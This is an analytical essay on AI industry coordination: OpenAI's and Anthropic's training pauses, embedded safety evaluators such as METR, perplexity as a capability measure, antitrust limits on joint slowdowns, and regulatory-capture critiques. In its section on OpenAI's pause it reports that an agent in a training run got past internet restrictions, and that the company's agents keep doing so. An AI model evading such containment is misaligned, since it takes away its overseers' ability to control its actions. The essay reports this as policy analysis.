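| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Only as a public promise | Staff time and some risk to secrets | Partly, through published findings | No |
| White House accord | Not legally | The work of setting up controls and an audit | The appointment of an auditor, but not the auditor's access | No |
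| OpenAI's September pause | No, OpenAI decides when to resume | Training time | Not directly | No |
| Anthropic's delay | No, Anthropic decides when to start | At least six weeks | Not directly, though its share prospectus mentions a delay | No |
| Anthropic's wait of 14 days before using a new model for capability research | Only as a company rule | Two weeks of such use per model | Only through evaluators inside the company | No |

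OpenAI paused after trouble with its own systems. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past internet restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It probably did, but a company whose agents keep getting past restrictions also has legal and commercial reasons to stop. The pause is fairly good evidence that OpenAI will stop when it thinks its own models are dangerous, but much weaker evidence that it would stop because of a danger at another company or wait for a rival that had stopped.

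Amodei said no particular incident had caused Anthropic's six-week delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay applies to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and compliance, with more than 100 other employees to follow. But smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

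The most detailed sceptical account is Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. Anthropic also released new versions of its models on 9 November, so its sales did not have to wait. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but a widely followed stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't prove investors liked the delay.

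Tech Trenches also gives the best reason to believe that the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal liability, whereas one in an essay usually harms only the writer's reputation. However, Anthropic gave the purpose of the delay as protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, which a company that cared only about its own property might also do.

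That makes the delay only partly a costly signal. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60% chance that Anthropic would keep a pacing agreement. If a company that would keep one has a 50% chance of making such a delay, and a company that wouldn't has a 30% chance, the delay should raise the rival's estimate to about 71% (0.30/0.42). That is above the two-thirds threshold in the one-round assurance game. An endorsement that the first kind of company would make 95% of the time, and the second 90% of the time, would raise the estimate only to about 61%. These figures are illustrative, but the delay deserves more weight than the replies of 12 September.

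Neither pause was coordinated. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the month that OpenAI paused, and nothing on record suggests that either company asked the other to wait. Similar pressures are enough to explain why they acted alike. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at both companies believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

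The companies' known joint work in 2026 is narrower: the safety work that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed in September, and their exchange of information about distillation. A company can decide on its own to pause without having to trust anyone, but its rivals remain free to go ahead, which gives it a reason to keep its pauses short.

### How the November proposals differ

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's post, which proposed two principles for shared industry standards. Developers should limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, and they should pass each capability threshold only after showing that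 they have adequate safeguards. The same day, Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

| Issue | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Congress should legislate, and states should mostly be free to go further | The post calls for common standards and doesn't say who should write them |
| Enforcement | A government body could block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model | The post sets no penalty |
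| Measurement | A regulator would set the capability thresholds | Perplexity, used alongside other evaluations |
| Self-improvement | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next | No specific rule |
| Action already taken | The delayed training run and the 14-day wait | The pause in September and the publication of OpenAI's perplexity figures |

The proposals overlap more than the table suggests. Amodei considered two ways of pacing, a cap on the computing power used to advance capabilities and a ban on passing capability thresholds without matching safeguards. He preferred the ban, which is very close to OpenAI's second principle. Altman had already welcomed a federal framework in September, so OpenAI's silence on the government's role isn't opposition. OpenAI went further than Amodei in one respect, because it would limit even a perfectly aligned system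 if people could no longer understand it.

The largest practical difference is in measurement. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Models read text in short pieces called tokens. If a model gives the tokens that come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

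One attraction is that a rival with access to the model's probabilities could calculate the figure for itself. But UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that developers calculate it differently. For example, suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, e^−200. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their perplexities are e^2 (about 7.4) and e^2.5 (about 12.2), although they predict the passage equally well. Developers could fix this by agreeing on a text and measuring per character. A harder problem is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

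OpenAI's first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can see and understand what a model is doing. No single number measures that, and according to the post, applying the standards will require judgement. Two companies that distrust each other will find it much easier to agree on a number than on a judgement, unless someone they both accept makes the judgement.

Amodei's plan would have a referee only if Congress created one, and eleven weeks after his first essay there were no new laws. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts that they have enough force. A developer could write a risk report that met the rules but revealed little, and Amodei's essay doesn't explain who would decide whether a report was good enough.

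thezvi also asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined it. In January Amodei had said he would prefer a joint pause if he could rely on it. In November he called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. These positions are compatible if he was thinking in November of a pause that China ignored. But his rivals need to know the answer before they can treat pacing as an assurance game.

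### What came of the embedded evaluators

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator six days after Amodei's pledge. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report. The announcement describes investment by both companies rather than a fee, although The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion.

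Accenture was a poor choice for an independent evaluator of Anthropic. It already had a partnership with Anthropic under which 30,000 people would be trained on Claude, and it expected its work with partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double in a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they inspect, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture appears not to meet that standard. Anthropic was also funding Accenture's work directly, although it said the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments.

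METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, is a more convincing evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Within weeks METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the acceleration probably came from AI itself. A rival could not have learned this from Anthropic's products alone. The finding was also awkward for Anthropic because the company was calling for a slowdown.

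OpenAI took longer, announcing its own arrangement with METR and Apollo Research in mid-November, about nine weeks after Altman's promise. At the start of December, thezvi judged that the developers were doing good things but were not granting the full access they had promised, because they had intellectual property to protect.

If METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, it could confirm to each that the other had kept a commitment. Neither company can do this for itself, and METR could do it without passing on either company's methods. This would only work if the companies let it publish bad news. Amodei promised that Anthropic could remove sensitive information from a report, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. METR can only publish or leave, whereas the nuclear industry's inspectors at INPO had a regulator behind them that could close a plant.

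Critics also doubt METR's independence. The American Conservative says METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. These ties would matter most if METR were judging between Anthropic and a competitor. OpenAI, the competitor that a bias toward Anthropic would hurt most, still accepted METR, which suggests it did not think Anthropic controlled METR. Adding a second evaluator without such ties would still make a joint agreement more credible.

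### Why the law treats pace differently from threats

The antitrust ban on agreements to restrict output applies much more readily to a joint slowdown than to a shared warning. If one developer tells another that a certain prompt defeats its safeguards, both can repair their models and still compete as hard as before. If they agree not to release a better model until spring, customers wait longer for it, and neither company has to fear that the other will release one first. A slowdown would work because it removes that competitive pressure, which antitrust law exists to preserve.

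In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US antitrust law, said in a joint statement that competitors may share information about cybersecurity threats. According to Mondaq, the statement covers technical information such as signs of an attack and defensive measures. The agencies thought sharing this was unlikely to harm competition if companies designed the exchange properly. The statement doesn't cover prices, output, costs or strategic plans. By analogy, AI developers could probably exchange reports of model flaws, misuse and incidents, but the start date of a company's next training run looks much more like a strategic plan.

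Officials showed little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption in September 2026. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance. Two former officials, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption. Members of Congress and smaller technology companies worried that an exemption would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

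The officials are probably right about tests and threat reports, but they did not solve the problem of how rivals could agree to slow down. Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and is also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Holland & Knight finds only partial protection in existing laws, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which shields some joint research. A developer could ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, which says whether the department would challenge a specific plan. But the letter would not bind state governments or private plaintiffs, and four consumers had already sued over the September statements.

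Fear of a lawsuit can also discourage cooperation that is legal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reported worries at AI developers that working with competitors might attract regulators, a year before the consumers filed their suit. An earlier Lawfare article proposed that the agencies promise to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against its harm to competition, instead of treating it as automatically illegal.

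A statute would avoid much of the antitrust difficulty, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. This is one reason for Amodei to prefer legislation. US law also generally allows competitors to lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition. Antitrust law therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI published separate plans on 30 November instead of a joint proposal to Congress. They may have disagreed about the content, or each may have wanted the credit.

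### Whether the calls serve the companies that made them

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has made the best-known objection. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening the public to get rules that suited it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that after Amodei's first essay, Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended to form a cartel. He dared them to slow down voluntarily. After the second essay, he argued that a large developer could afford the fixed costs of testing and auditing but makers of small custom models could not.

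Il Foglio explains how a company could gain from rules that also restrict it. Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators, then asks governments to impose them on everyone. If the evaluators burden its competitors more than they burden Anthropic, it gains a competitive advantage.

Amodei said in August that Anthropic's proposals favoured smaller companies, and he also argued that the effect of regulation depended on what it contained, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). If he is right, Sacks's point about small custom models is a weak objection to rules that apply only above a high capability threshold. The objection is stronger for a company just below the leaders, such as Meta, which would have to meet the same requirements with less AI revenue to pay for them.

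Townhall complained that the first essay proposed audits, which a large company can easily afford, and ignored legal liability, which could cost Anthropic far more. In the second essay Amodei wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes, and that states should still be able to pass stricter laws. A company that wanted rules only to shelter itself would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. But Anthropic's lobbying was less clear than the essay. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October, and that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

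Other critics saw Anthropic's warnings as marketing. Warning that a product may be dangerously powerful can make it sound valuable, and Anthropic published its September essay two months before it sold shares to the public and its November essay eleven days after trading began. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) judged that Anthropic's leaders were sincere and that the dispute was a real disagreement about the technology. It also quoted a critic, Liron Shapira, who accepted that the employees were sincere but thought the company was hypocritical because it kept building AI and benefited from presenting safety as a problem.

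Sacks's dare was a good test of sincerity, and Anthropic has partly met it by delaying a training run before any law required it to. The delay does not show what Anthropic's motives are, but a rival does not need to know them. If pacing is good for Anthropic's business, a rival has more reason to expect Anthropic to keep a pacing agreement, but also more reason to read the terms closely, since Anthropic will have proposed the ones that suit it best.
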